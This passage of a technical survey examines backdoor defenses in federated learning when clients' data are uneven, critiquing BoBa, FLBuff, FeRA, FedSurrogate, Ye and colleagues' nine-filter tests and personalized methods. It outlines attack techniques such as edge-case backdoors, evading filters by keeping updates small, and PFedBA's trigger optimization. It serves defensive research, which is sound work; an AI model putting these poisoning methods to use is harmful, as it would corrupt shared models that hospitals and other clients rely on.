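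When $f = 0$, the lower bound on the error is zero, but the guarantee for Krum in the section on filters still allows an error of six times the honest spread, since Krum discards all updates but one. Mixing removes this error because every client's neighbors are then all the clients, so every $y_i$ equals the plain average. If attackers are rare and honest clients differ moderately, the unavoidable error is small, which is the best argument for treating uneven data as a solvable problem. Some researchers argue that honest clients can differ too much for any such method to work.

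The guarantees for bucketing and mixing concern the average loss over honest clients' data, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. If one photograph in a thousand shows a car with a racing stripe, and a backdoor raises the loss on those photographs from 0.1 to 5, the average loss rises by about 0.005. A guarantee that allows a larger error than that can't rule out the backdoor. A backdoor with a pixel trigger, which no honest client's images contain, doesn't raise the average loss at all. The Byzantine-robust rules that bucketing and mixing improve have the same weakness.

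### Comparing clients that hold the same classes

Four recent defenses directly target backdoors. The figures that follow all come from their designers' own tests, none of which compared a defense with any of the other three.

In *BoBa*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that outlier detection fails on uneven data because the server doesn't know which clients should resemble each other. BoBa uses each client's update to estimate which classes its data contains, then compares clients that share a class.

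The estimate uses the network's last layer, which turns internal features into one score per class. For a training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus 1 if the class is correct, and the predicted probability alone if it isn't. Only the correct class gets a negative number. The server can't see these gradients, but it can add up the last layer's changes for each class $c$, which gives

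$$u_c = \sum_j (y_{j,c} - p_{j,c})\,o_j$$

Here $y_{j,c}$ is 1 if example $j$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, $p_{j,c}$ is the predicted probability and $o_j$ is the sum of the layer's inputs, which is never negative in common designs. Suppose a client has eight examples of one class, two of another and none of a third. If the model gives every class a probability of one third and $o_j = 1$, the three sums are 4.7, −1.3 and −3.3, and the server can tell which class dominates. In the same way, it can tell which disease dominates a hospital's data, which the hospital may have joined federated learning to keep private.

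BoBa then forms one cluster per class and places each client in several of them. A greedy procedure removes clients from crowded clusters until the clusters are about the same size and each client belongs to about the same number of clusters. In one example with 12 clients, it produced ten clusters of five to seven clients, with every client in exactly five clusters.

Inside each cluster, every client votes for the half of the cluster whose updates are closest in direction to its own. The server computes these votes, so attackers can't falsify them. A client with $K_i$ votes gets a weight proportional to $e^{K_i}$. Counting votes instead of adding up similarities limits how much attackers gain by sending identical updates. But because the weights are exponential, a client with five fewer votes than another gets less than 1 percent of the other's weight.

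With 50 clients, 5 of them malicious, and 10 chosen per round, BoBa held the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 between 0.2 and 0.9 percent against four attacks. These rates are higher than the figure in the abstract, which is below 0.1 percent. FedAvg's rate ranged from 17.8 to 96.0 percent, and Krum's was higher still under all four attacks. BoBa's main-task accuracy was 70 to 72 percent, slightly better than FedAvg's. BoBa's attack success rate stayed low until about 30 percent of clients were malicious.

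The data in these tests weren't very uneven. Wang and colleagues spread 60 percent of the images evenly, sorted the rest by class, cut them into 1,000 pieces and gave each client 20. If they dealt the pieces at random, the average distance from an even mix is about 0.2 on the measure from the first section. Their most uneven setting, with all the images sorted, is about 0.5, while a Dirichlet split at alpha 1.0 is about 0.7. The low attack success rates across all their settings therefore weren't measured on the splits where other filters fail.

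BoBa could treat a client with narrow data badly. If only one hospital has examples of a disease, no other client can vote for that disease's cluster. Wang and colleagues also deliberately set the number of clusters per client high enough to reduce the influence of clients with very few classes. The server also discards an update if its client scored below the median in the previous round, which must catch honest clients even when nobody attacks. They report no false positive rate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

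### Separating uneven data from backdoors in a model's responses

A server can also look at how a client's model responds to examples instead of at its parameters. In *Buffer is All You Need*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that honest models' responses spread out a little in all directions as clients' data become more uneven, while a backdoor shifts a model's responses far in one direction. Their defense, FLBuff, trains a separate encoder network to widen the gap between honest and backdoored models.

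The server runs a small set of auxiliary examples through each client's model and records the outputs of the second-to-last layer. The encoder turns these outputs into points. To train it, the server needs outputs from known honest models, $b_i$ after encoding, and known backdoored ones, $m_z$. For each pair of honest models, the training loss is

$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{b_i \cdot b_j/\tau}}{e^{b_i \cdot b_j/\tau} + \sum_z e^{b_i \cdot m_z/\tau}}$$

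where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar points from dissimilar ones. The loss is small when honest models lie close together and far from every backdoored one. During federated training, the server encodes each client's outputs, counts how often each client is among the nearest half of another client's neighbors, and weights clients by the exponential of that count, much as BoBa does.

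The defense depends on labeled malicious updates, which the server has to produce by simulating an attack. Lyu and colleagues trained the encoder only on evenly split data and one basic attack with a fixed trigger. They then used it against three other attacks, including a distributed backdoor and model replacement, and on data it hadn't been trained for. If this transfer is reliable, the server doesn't have to guess which attack it will face or how unevenly the data will be split. An attacker could still break the defense with a backdoor that shifts the responses in some other direction. However, the encoder kept the attack success rate below 2 percent against an attacker who knew the defense and trained its model to respond like honest ones.

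The five kinds of uneven data in their tests are:

- a Dirichlet split with alpha 0.3;
- a split in which 30 percent of the examples of each class go to one group of clients and the rest to the other groups;
- two classes per client;
- random noise added to each client's examples, which produces feature skew;
- different amounts of data per client.

Giving each client two of ten classes puts its data at a distance of 1.6 from an even mix, which is far more uneven than any of BoBa's settings. With 100 clients, 20 percent of them malicious, and 10 chosen per round, the attack success rate never exceeded 1.42 percent on three image datasets and a set of film reviews. The rate against FLAME reached 18.6 percent on CIFAR-10 when clients held different amounts of data, and the rate for model replacement against FLTrust reached 48.0 percent there. Both defenses did much better when the data was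 split evenly.

FLBuff's main results include accuracy only without an attack, and no false positive rate. These omissions matter because a client's weight grows exponentially with the number of other clients that have it as a neighbor. In a round with 10 clients, one that appears among eight others' neighbors gets about 150 times the weight of one that appears among three others' neighbors. FLBuff can therefore give an honest minority client almost no weight without flagging anyone, and a low attack success rate wouldn't reveal it.

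In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) introduce FeRA, which looks for attackers among the clients whose models' responses vary least. They expect backdoor training to make a model's responses more uniform, because it has to map every triggered input to the same label in round after round. Honest clients with different data should produce more varied responses. If that is right, uneven data should make attackers easier to find, as Fung and colleagues hoped with FoolsGold.

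The server runs 64 root examples through each client's model and through the shared model, and takes the difference between their outputs at the second-to-last layer. It measures how much these differences vary in their main direction ($\sigma_i$) and how large they are overall ($\delta_i$). After rescaling both by their median and typical range across clients, it combines them into one score:

$$s_i = 0.6\,\tilde\sigma_i + 0.4\,\tilde\delta_i$$

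The server flags a client if it ranks in the lower half on this score, in the lower half on how closely its parameters align with the shared model's, and in the top 40 percent on similarity to its nearest other client. To catch magnified updates, a separate check flags clients whose $\sigma_i$ is far above the median.

Because FeRA sets its limits by rank within each round, it will probably flag honest clients even in rounds without attackers. If the three rankings were independent, it would flag about 10 percent of the clients in such a round. With 10 clients per round, the main check can flag at most four, and the experiments also cap attackers at 40 percent of a round. The main results include no false positive rate for FeRA.

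With FeRA running, Obioma and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 1.67 percent on uneven data, but that figure covers only Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Their broader test of FeRA on CIFAR-10 averages eight attacks. It used 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious by default, and a model that had already trained for 2,000 rounds.

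| Dirichlet alpha | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 7.63 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 2.75 | 1.47 |
| Accuracy under attack | 79.80 | 84.95 | 90.83 | 90.41 | 91.81 |
| Accuracy without attack | 80.15 | 85.26 | 91.47 | 91.84 | 92.16 |

The last column is labeled IID, although a Dirichlet split at alpha 1.0 normally isn't. At alpha 0.1, three attacks succeeded between 12.8 and 18.7 percent of the time, and the other five stayed below 6 percent. FeRA therefore weakens where clients differ most, contrary to what its premise suggests. It still weakens far less than the older filters do in other tests.

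Accuracy is 12 points lower at alpha 0.1 than in the last column, but the attacks cause very little of that drop, since accuracy is just as low without them. The table can't show how much of the loss comes from uneven data and how much from FeRA. In the separate Neurotoxin test at alpha 0.2, accuracy was 84.05 percent with FeRA and 88.26 percent with no defense. FeRA probably caused much of that gap, because the undefended model learned from equally uneven data, although Obioma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of learning from such data.

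An attack called Anticipate, in which the attacker plans updates around what later honest training will do, got past the main check completely, with a success rate of 95.53 percent. The check for magnified updates reduced this to 1.84 percent. An attacker who avoided both checks had a success rate of 10.92 percent on CIFAR-10. FeRA has looser requirements for its root data than FLTrust. When the server used images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, the success rate of Neurotoxin rose only from 1.35 to 3.64 percent and accuracy fell by about 3 points.

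### Reducing the cost of a wrong flag

A defense that can't avoid false positives can reduce the harm they cause. FeRA keeps flagged clients in the average but multiplies their updates by 0.1, so a flagged client keeps a tenth of its influence, whether it is honest or an attacker.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to correct wrong flags before the server acts on them. Their defense has three stages.

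1. **Find the suspects.** For each layer of the network, the server computes how much the clients' updates disagree in direction. It picks the five layers with the most disagreement, where a backdoor should concentrate, and clusters the clients on those layers alone. Clients outside the majority cluster become suspects.
2. **Correct the list.** The server scores every client on a fixed set of later layers and averages the score over all rounds so far. It adds trusted clients with outlying scores to the suspects and rescues suspects whose record looks honest.
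3. **Replace what carries the backdoor.** For each remaining suspect, the server overwrites the five critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client. The suspect's other layers stay. The result enters the average with a weight of 0.3, while rescued clients get 0.7 and trusted ones 1.

Suppose the server trusts 15 of 20 clients outright, rescues one and confirms four as malicious. The weights add up to 16.9, so each trusted client has 5.9 percent of the influence, the rescued one 4.1 percent and each confirmed one 1.8 percent. If one of the four is honest, part of its update still reaches the model, but so does part of any backdoor that an attacker hid in the layers the server left unchanged.

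The published description of the second stage contradicts itself. The score is

$$s_j = \frac{(w_j - \bar w)\cdot \bar g}{\|w_j - \bar w\|\,\|\bar g\|}$$

where $w_j$ holds client $j$'s parameters in the chosen layers, $\bar w$ is the average over clients and $\bar g$ the average update. Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients score high and attackers low, but their algorithm rescues suspects with low scores and demotes trusted clients with high ones. Anyone who rebuilds the defense would have to consult the code, which is public.

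The tests used 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and Dirichlet data splits with alpha 0.5. The table averages the attack success rate and accuracy over three attacks: a plain trigger, a distributed backdoor and Neurotoxin. The false positive rates are ranges over the same attacks.

| Data | Defense | ASR | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 81.9% | 90.1% | – |
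| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 1.8% | 83.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedSurrogate | 1.8% | 87.7% | 5.2–9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 76.6% | 69.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAME | 0.3% | 56.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedSurrogate | 0.2% | 66.7% | 2.3–7.9% |

FLAME stops the backdoors about as well, but when run for all 100 rounds, as here, it loses much more accuracy than its designers measured in a single late round. Its false positive rate is also suspiciously constant, between 31.4 and 32.0 percent on every dataset and attack. FLAME must keep a cluster of at least 11 of the 20 clients. If it usually keeps about that many, all honest, it excludes 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31 percent, and the rate comes more from the clustering rule than from the data.

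FedSurrogate's false positive rate was 1.1 to 1.2 percent on the simpler image sets. The claim that the rate stays below 10 percent holds for the three main attacks. Against an attack that poisons only the few layers a backdoor needs, the rate rose to 16.4 percent on CIFAR-10, though the backdoor still succeeded only 1.08 percent of the time. Rescuing suspects improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.56 points, more than any other stage, which supports the idea that correcting wrong flags is worthwhile.

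FedSurrogate assumes an honest majority but fails before attackers reach one half. The attack success rate was still below 1.6 percent with 35 percent of clients malicious, but it rose to 15.3 percent at 40 percent and 74.9 percent at 45 percent. The scoring also benefits from having all 20 clients take part in each of the 100 rounds. A phone that takes part once or twice would have almost no record that the server could use to rescue it.

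Rescuing honest clients also depends on a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell from 24.7 to 3.7 percent as Abacha and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, and they adopted 0.4. They could use the false positive rate to choose the threshold because they knew which clients were malicious. They tested only one uneven split, alpha 0.5, so it is unclear whether the same threshold would still rescue honest clients at alpha 0.1.

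## The case that filtering fails when honest clients differ enough

FedSurrogate and the other recent defenses assume that a server can allow for differences between honest clients and still have enough evidence to recognize an attack. Skeptics doubt this, partly because theory suggests that backdoors are hard to prevent or find in any large model, and partly because established filters failed in tests as clients' data became more uneven.

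The theory comes from Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, the paper that introduced edge-case backdoors.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify it. Unlike a backdoor attack, it leaves the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that, in certain networks, a backdoor exists whenever adversarial examples exist.

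Suppose the attacker has picked a set $D_{\text{edge}}$ of rare inputs and a wrong label for each. Suppose also that altering each of these inputs by less than $\varepsilon$ would be enough to get the wrong label. Then the attacker can get the same wrong labels on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights $W_l$ of a single layer, without affecting the output for any ordinary training example. The change needs to be no larger than

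$$\|W_l - W'_l\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

where $\rho_l$ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. Formally, it is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the layer's inputs for every example, and it approaches zero when the layer can barely tell some examples apart.

In an invented example, a layer scores three numbers using the weights (0.6, −0.6, 0.1). A positive score means "plane" and a negative one "truck". An ordinary plane, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.6, and an ordinary truck, (0, 1, 0), scores −0.6. A rare plane, (0, 0, 1), scores 0.1, which is correct. Adversarially altering it to (0, 0.5, 1) would lower the score to −0.2. The attacker can give the unaltered rare plane the same score by changing the third weight from 0.1 to −0.2, which leaves the two ordinary scores unchanged. That change has size 0.3, within the theorem's limit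 of 0.5.

If the rare plane were represented as (1, 0, 0.1), almost the same as the ordinary plane, lowering its score by 0.3 would require changing the third weight by 3. Backdoors on unusual inputs need smaller changes, which is part of why Wang and colleagues target those inputs.

The theorem also implies that making a network safe from backdoors would require making it safe from adversarial examples, which they called a major open problem. The result covers only fully connected networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs) and bounded weights. It also requires the examples' activations at the layer to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many inputs as there are examples. Their experiments used 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 784 rare images, so the layer would need more than 50,000 inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network is convolutional,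 and its fully connected layers have 512 inputs each, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The idea behind the theorem may still hold roughly, since they found a wider version of that network easier to backdoor than a thinner one.

The theorem shows that backdoored parameters exist close to the clean ones, but it does not involve clients, uneven data or aggregation rules. An attacker in federated learning also has to get the server to adopt those parameters, so a server that excluded every attacker would be safe even though they exist.

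### How hard a finished model is to check

Wang and colleagues also ask whether a defender could inspect the trained model and find the backdoor. They generously assume that the defender knows the correct answer $g(x)$ for every input, so the defender only has to decide whether the network $f$ ever disagrees with $g$.

They prove that checking whether a network disagrees with a given function on any input is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-term clauses. They turn any such formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the formula can be satisfied, and compare the network with a function that is always zero. A fast method for finding disagreements would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

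NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method could still work on most networks people train. The proof also treats any wrong answer as a backdoor. A model with 90 percent accuracy disagrees with $g$ on a tenth of its inputs, and a few test images are enough to show it. The proof doesn't cover the defender's narrower problem of finding out whether somebody planted a particular error.

A second proposition concerns defenders who search for the trigger by following gradients. It describes two simple functions that are both zero on nearly all inputs and differ only in a tiny region, so a search that starts outside the region has no slope to follow. The published proof mistakenly places this region where the average of an input's coordinates exceeds 1/2, which is half of the space for uniformly distributed inputs. Moving the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument, because the region's probability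 is then at most $e^{-n/8}$ for inputs with $n$ coordinates, which is about $10^{-167}$ for a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$).

Both results are about searching a finished model, whereas a filter compares the updates that clients send, which may be easier. In the repaired construction, for example, a server that looked at the parameters of the two functions would immediately see that they differ.

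Wang and colleagues leave open whether a defense could stop their attacks. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 200 clients held data split at alpha 0.5, ten took part in each round, and one attacker joined every tenth round with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labeled "truck". When the attacker could only poison its data, Krum and Multi-Krum kept the backdoor out but harmed honest clients with unusual planes. When the attacker also controlled its training and kept its model very close to the shared one, it got past both defenses, as well as norm clipping, the geometric median and weak noise. The attacker had to tune that distance by trial, from 2 down to 0.5, and shrink it each round. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger, because when it picked the attacker's update it ignored all the honest ones.

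### Nine filters on uneven data

The experimental evidence comes mostly from Ye and colleagues, who tested nine filters on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), EMNIST, FEMNIST and LOAN. By default there were 100 clients, 25 of them chosen per round, and 30 percent were malicious. The attackers used a distributed backdoor and poisoned a fifth of their data. A filter again counted as successful if it kept the attack success rate below 20 percent and reduced main-task accuracy by at most 3 points.

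With these numbers, an average round has 7.5 attackers among 25 clients. Attackers outnumber honest clients in less than 1 percent of rounds, so attacker majorities can't explain the failures.

Ye and colleagues break every filter down into three steps:

1. **Metric.** The server measures something about each client, such as all the parameters of its update, its last layer only, or its model's outputs on clean examples.
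2. **Amplification.** It makes differences between clients easier to see by comparing the measurements with one another, with a trusted reference or with the client's own history.
3. **Identification.** It decides whom to exclude, either by a preset number or threshold or by clustering.

Six of the nine filters are FLAME, FreqFed, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FLShield and CrowdGuard. This report has not yet described the other three. Multi-Metrics adds up each client's distances to all the others and keeps a preset number of clients. FL-Defender measures distances between clients' last layers and treats the median client as trustworthy. FLDetector predicts each client's update from its previous update and the recent movement of the shared model, and flags clients whose updates don't match the prediction.

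The next table lists attack success rates with the defense running, grouped by type of skew and measured mainly on CIFAR-10. In the label-skew tests, each client had two or three classes, or the data was divided using Dirichlet splits at alpha 0.1 and 0.5. For feature skew, the experimenters added a different amount of random noise to each client's images, and for quantity skew they varied only how many images each client had.

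| Defense | Label skew | Feature skew | Quantity skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Fails at alpha 0.1 (91.87%) | Works | Weaker, but works on CIFAR-10 |
| FreqFed | Fails at alpha 0.1 (93.45%) | Works | Weaker |
| FLDetector | Fails at alpha 0.1 (96.3%) | Works | Works |
| FLShield | Fails at alpha 0.1 and with two classes (above 93%) | Works | Works |
| FoolsGold | Fails (above 92%) | Works | Works |
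| CrowdGuard | Fails (above 90%) | Works | Fails (above 90%) |
| FL-Defender | Fails (above 95%) | Fails, with some reduction | Fails, with some reduction |
| FLTrust | Fails (above 92%) | Fails | Fails |
| Multi-Metrics | Mostly fails (above 90%) | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |

FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can act. By then the backdoor is already in the model and fades slowly, so Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by its true positive rate. For the other filters, a true positive rate above 95 percent was generally enough to keep the backdoor out, and lower rates let it through. FLTrust's rate was usually between 45 and 55 percent, so about four of the 7.5 attackers in an average round got past it.

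Label skew did the most damage. It makes the attackers' updates vary as well as the honest ones, because the attackers' ordinary data is uneven too. This especially weakens filters that use the last layer, which reflects a client's mix of classes as well as any backdoor. FoolsGold relies on attackers' updates resembling one another in that layer, and under label skew they no longer do.

Breaking a filter into steps helps show which part failed. FL-Defender failed under quantity skew even though its measurements clearly separated honest and malicious clients, because the median it used as a reference fell partly among the malicious ones. FLAME still worked in some cases where its measurements of the two groups overlapped, because its better clustering method, HDBSCAN, excludes any client that is hard to group with the majority.

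Feature skew made almost no difference, but the test was mild. Noise strength rose evenly from 0.001 for the first client to 0.1 for the last, while labels and data amounts were balanced across clients. Most defenses also worked on FEMNIST, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the task being easy. They concede that these two cases do not come close to covering the differences between real clients, such as hospitals with different scanners.

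The ranking reversed on LOAN, where only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded. Both had failed under label skew on images. The LOAN clients hold data from different states, but the states have similar shares of good and bad loans, so the last layer differed between clients mainly because of the backdoor. This suggests that a filter's performance on one kind of uneven data is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

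Other papers agree that uneven data weakens filters. *Coward* (2025) analyzed one malicious client with a pixel trigger and found that its updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, some of whom had a lot of very lopsided data. The paper concludes that uneven data blurs the distinction between honest and malicious clients that passive detection relies on. It argues for proactive detection, in which the server plants a signal in the model and inspects what clients send back. Planting a signal can also cause false alarms, and in one of the paper's tests it made the misjudgment of honest clients worse. *FedBAP* (2025) tested existing defenses on CIFAR-10 and found that most of them lost both protection and accuracy as the split became less even. Its own defense held up, but new defenses usually do well in the papers that introduce them.

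#### Hard tasks and cautious attackers

Defenses also failed for reasons other than uneven data. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images from more varied sources, nearly every defense failed in nearly every setting. FLShield failed there even when the data was IID. Defenses also failed more often when Ye and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with larger networks. They attribute these failures to honest clients' models varying more on harder tasks, even when the clients' data is similar.

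Under several filters, attackers also did worse when they poisoned more of their data, because their updates stood out more. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20 percent of their images but succeeded when they poisoned 40 or 50 percent. In the same setting, FLAME failed when attackers trained for one pass over their data but succeeded when they trained for three or more. Attackers choose both how much data to poison and how long to train, so a filter that works only against heavy poisoning gives little protection against attackers who hold back.

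### Where the breaking point lies

Ye and colleagues then tested when each of the three best defenses starts to fail on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. They lowered alpha from 1.0 to 0.1 in one series of tests and the number of classes per client from ten to one in another. On CIFAR-10, FLAME became ineffective when alpha fell below about 0.4, but when they varied the number of classes, it became ineffective only when each client had a single class. They take this as evidence that every defense fails once the data is uneven enough across clients.

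That boundary differs between the two series. By the distance measure from the first section, clients average about 1.0 from an even mix under a Dirichlet split at alpha 0.4, while every client is at 1.6 with two classes each. FLAME failed on the Dirichlet split but worked on the more uneven two-class split, so the degree of label skew can't be the whole explanation.

The amount of data per client may be part of the reason. When each client gets a fixed number of classes, all clients have about the same number of images. A Dirichlet draw for each class also makes the totals uneven, and at alpha 0.1 nearly one client in five ends up with fewer than 100 images, compared with an average of 500. Ye and colleagues found that attackers with little data send updates with a fainter trace of the backdoor. Uneven amounts alone didn't defeat FLAME on CIFAR-10, so the harm probably comes from combining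 them with label skew. To judge whether a filter is safe, a server operator would need more than one number describing the clients' data, which the server can't see.

The most extreme test gave each honest client a single class and used an edge-case backdoor instead of the distributed one. Of the nine defenses, only FoolsGold succeeded, partly because of how many clients held similar data. About 17 or 18 of the 25 clients in a round are honest, so on average fewer than two of them hold each class, while seven or eight attackers all hold the same mislabeled images. The attackers are therefore the largest group of similar clients, which FoolsGold is designed to detect and a majority-based filter would accept.

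In the same test, FLDetector and FLShield rated attackers above honest clients. The shared model learned little from the honest clients, whose updates pointed in ten different directions, and much more from the attackers, whose updates agreed with each other. The model could predict the attackers' updates well, and the attackers' models had low losses on the examples that malicious validators held.

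### From nine failures to every filter

Ye and colleagues conclude that any filter must fail once clients differ enough, and that better metrics or clustering would bring only marginal gains. Nine failures alone can't establish that, so the conclusion depends on an argument about the extreme case. If every client holds classes that no other client has, no other client can check its labels.

If honest clients could have sent exactly the same updates as the attackers, no formula applied to those updates can tell the two groups apart. This argument is sound for that case, but it is much less clear how close real clients, or even those in the experiments, come to it.

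In the single-class experiment, the 70 honest clients shared ten classes, so about seven of them held each class and some held correctly labeled planes. FoolsGold also stopped the attack, which is a counterexample to the claim that every filter fails there. Ye and colleagues reply that an attacker could easily avoid FoolsGold by adding random noise to the malicious updates or training them to look different from one another. They are probably right, but this objection concerns attackers who adapt to the defense, and it would apply equally if all the clients had IID data.

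Attackers who adapt to the defense may be a bigger problem than differences in clients' data. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes 13 attacks tailored to particular defenses and reports results for seven. Most of the defenses failed with one or two malicious clients out of 20, and Multi-Metrics failed with four. With eight, attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against every defense tested, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high. The paper attributes these failures to most methods stopping either small malicious changes or large ones, which lets the attacker use the other size. This explanation doesn't mention uneven data, and it suggests that a defense against both sizes might do better.

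The ambiguity argument is also weaker for pixel triggers. An honest client might well hold unusual planes, but no honest client has a white patch on a fifth of its images, all with the same label. A malicious update then always differs from an honest one, though whether the difference is large enough to detect depends on the attack and the data. Information from outside the round can also help. In the edge-case example, a few correctly labeled Southwest planes in a root dataset would expose the attacker, if the server knew to include them.

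Some newer filters may be exceptions. Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate on only one uneven split, alpha 0.5, where FLAME also succeeded in most of Ye and colleagues' tests. FeRA's low attack success rates at alpha 0.1 and FLBuff's with two classes per client are more relevant, because several of the nine filters failed on those splits. However, FeRA faced 10 percent malicious clients by default and FLBuff 20 percent, instead of 30, and their designers ran the tests. Until somebody else tests both defenses with 30 percent malicious clients on very uneven splits, these results are a reason to doubt the general claim but don't refute it.

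Ye and colleagues also seem to overstate one reason for their pessimism, that a single missed malicious update can spread a backdoor to every client and make later detection harder. By their own account, a true positive rate above 95 percent is usually enough, and at 95 percent a filter misses about three attackers every eight rounds, so occasional misses are evidently survivable. Their other reasons are stronger. Each update reflects only a few passes over a client's data, so it contains little evidence of a backdoor, and uneven data can change an update more than the backdoor does.

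Still, they recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where clients' data is only mildly uneven. They attribute the success of FLAME and FreqFed to comparing every pair of clients and clustering without a preset number of groups, and that of FLShield to examining final outputs, where backdoored models differ most from honest ones. This recommendation has weaker support than their negative findings. They tested the filters against the distributed backdoor, a simple attack, because a filter that can't stop it will do worse against an advanced one. That reasoning supports the negative findings, but a filter that stops a simple attack may still fail against an advanced one, so the successes in the table are little evidence that these filters would stop attackers who optimize their triggers.

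### Giving each client its own model

Ye and colleagues also recommend not relying on one shared model. In personalized federated learning, each client gets its own version, adapted to its own data. Under full model-sharing, a client receives the whole shared model and adjusts it, for example by fine-tuning (training it a little longer on local data). Under partial model-sharing, each client keeps some layers private and never sends them to the server. For example, FedRep keeps the final classification layer private and shares the layers that extract features. FedBN keeps private the batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing between other layers.

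Unlike a filter, personalization with private layers doesn't require the server to decide who is malicious, so the server doesn't exclude a hospital because its patients have a rare disease. Personalization was invented to handle uneven data, since a model adapted to local data is usually more accurate there than one model shared by all clients. If private layers also blocked backdoors, there would be little conflict between protecting the model and including unusual clients.

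The main evidence comes from Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. They ran 600 experiments with four attacks and six personalized methods on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with alpha 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A single malicious client poisoned its data and took part in every tenth round. Blended, the most effective attack on CIFAR-10, lays a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole photograph. Without personalization, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. FedRep kept its success rate below 20 percent and that of the other attacks below 10 percent, while accuracy stayed high. FedBN kept all four attacks below 20 percent on the larger network. In the same setting, Multi-Krum failed to stop Blended, and clipping, noise and Krum weakened it only by greatly reducing accuracy.

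To find out why FedRep resisted the backdoor, Qin and colleagues plotted the features its shared layers computed. The triggered images formed their own tight cluster, so the shared layers had learned the backdoor. But honest clients trained their private final layers only on clean data, so those layers never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

FedBN is one of the few defenses that work better when clients differ, because honest clients with uneven data end up with different normalization layers, which disrupt the signals the trigger relies on. When Qin and colleagues gave all clients IID data, the attack success rate rose, and on the larger network FedBN gave no protection.

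Full sharing didn't help. Ditto, a method that trains a private model but penalizes it for moving away from the shared one, reduced the attack's success only slightly when the penalty was weak, and learned much more slowly. Fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged even after 50 passes over the local data. Ye and colleagues nevertheless cite this study in support of personalization and recommend fine-tuning alongside partial sharing, arguing that a locally adapted model gradually forgets the backdoor.

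Qin and colleagues got better results with a variation in which each client reset the final layer to random values and trained only that layer on local data. On the larger network this cut Blended's success rate from 97.5 to 47.2 percent, so the backdoor still worked almost half the time. On a small network the rate fell from 76.7 to 13.8 percent. Accuracy rose by 3 points on the larger network and 1.6 on the small one. Retraining the final layer without resetting it had no effect, which fits the explanation that this layer links the triggered features to the attacker's label.

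#### An attack built for personalized models

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, argue that these results give a false sense of security. Their attack, PFedBA, optimizes the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task require nearly the same changes to the model. The attacker looks for a trigger $\delta$ that minimizes the distance between two gradients,

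$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\nabla_w L_{\text{clean}}(w) - \nabla_w L_{\text{trigger}}(w;\delta)\big\|_2$$

where $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the loss on ordinary examples and $L_{\text{trigger}}$ for the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. If the two gradients are close, an honest client that fine-tunes on clean data also reinforces the backdoor, instead of making the model forget it. A separate step tunes the trigger so that the current model already tends to give the attacker's label, which keeps the malicious update small and hard to spot.

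The attack was tested against ten personalized methods on four datasets, with 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, and ten clients chosen per round. Its success rate was above 80 percent in every combination, and accuracy was about the same as without an attack. The next table shows attack success rates on Fashion-MNIST at alpha 0.1 for fine-tuning and FedRep, with plain averaging and with three of the defenses from earlier sections added at the server. "Ordinary" means malicious clients who train on a fixed trigger without further tricks.

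| Server's rule | Fine-tuning, ordinary | Fine-tuning, PFedBA | FedRep, ordinary | FedRep, PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6% | 97.4% | 29.1% | 93.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5% | 98.1% | 23.2% | 91.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 24.7% | 96.9% | 16.0% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 9.8% | 96.0% | 22.9% | 87.0% |

Without any attack, the rates are about 10 percent. FLAME and fine-tuning together therefore stop the ordinary attack completely but do nothing against PFedBA, and the same is true of Multi-Krum. Fixed triggers still failed at alpha 0.1, even though it is outside FLAME's recommended range. This is also relevant to the advice to use FLAME.

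Lyu and colleagues' results for FedBN call for caution because its accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10 are identical to those of plain fine-tuning in five of the seven rows, including the one for PFedBA. One possible reason is that the networks had no batch normalization layers to keep private, in which case FedBN would be the same as fine-tuning. FedRep's results don't have this problem, and PFedBA reached a 99.4 percent attack success rate against it on CIFAR-10.

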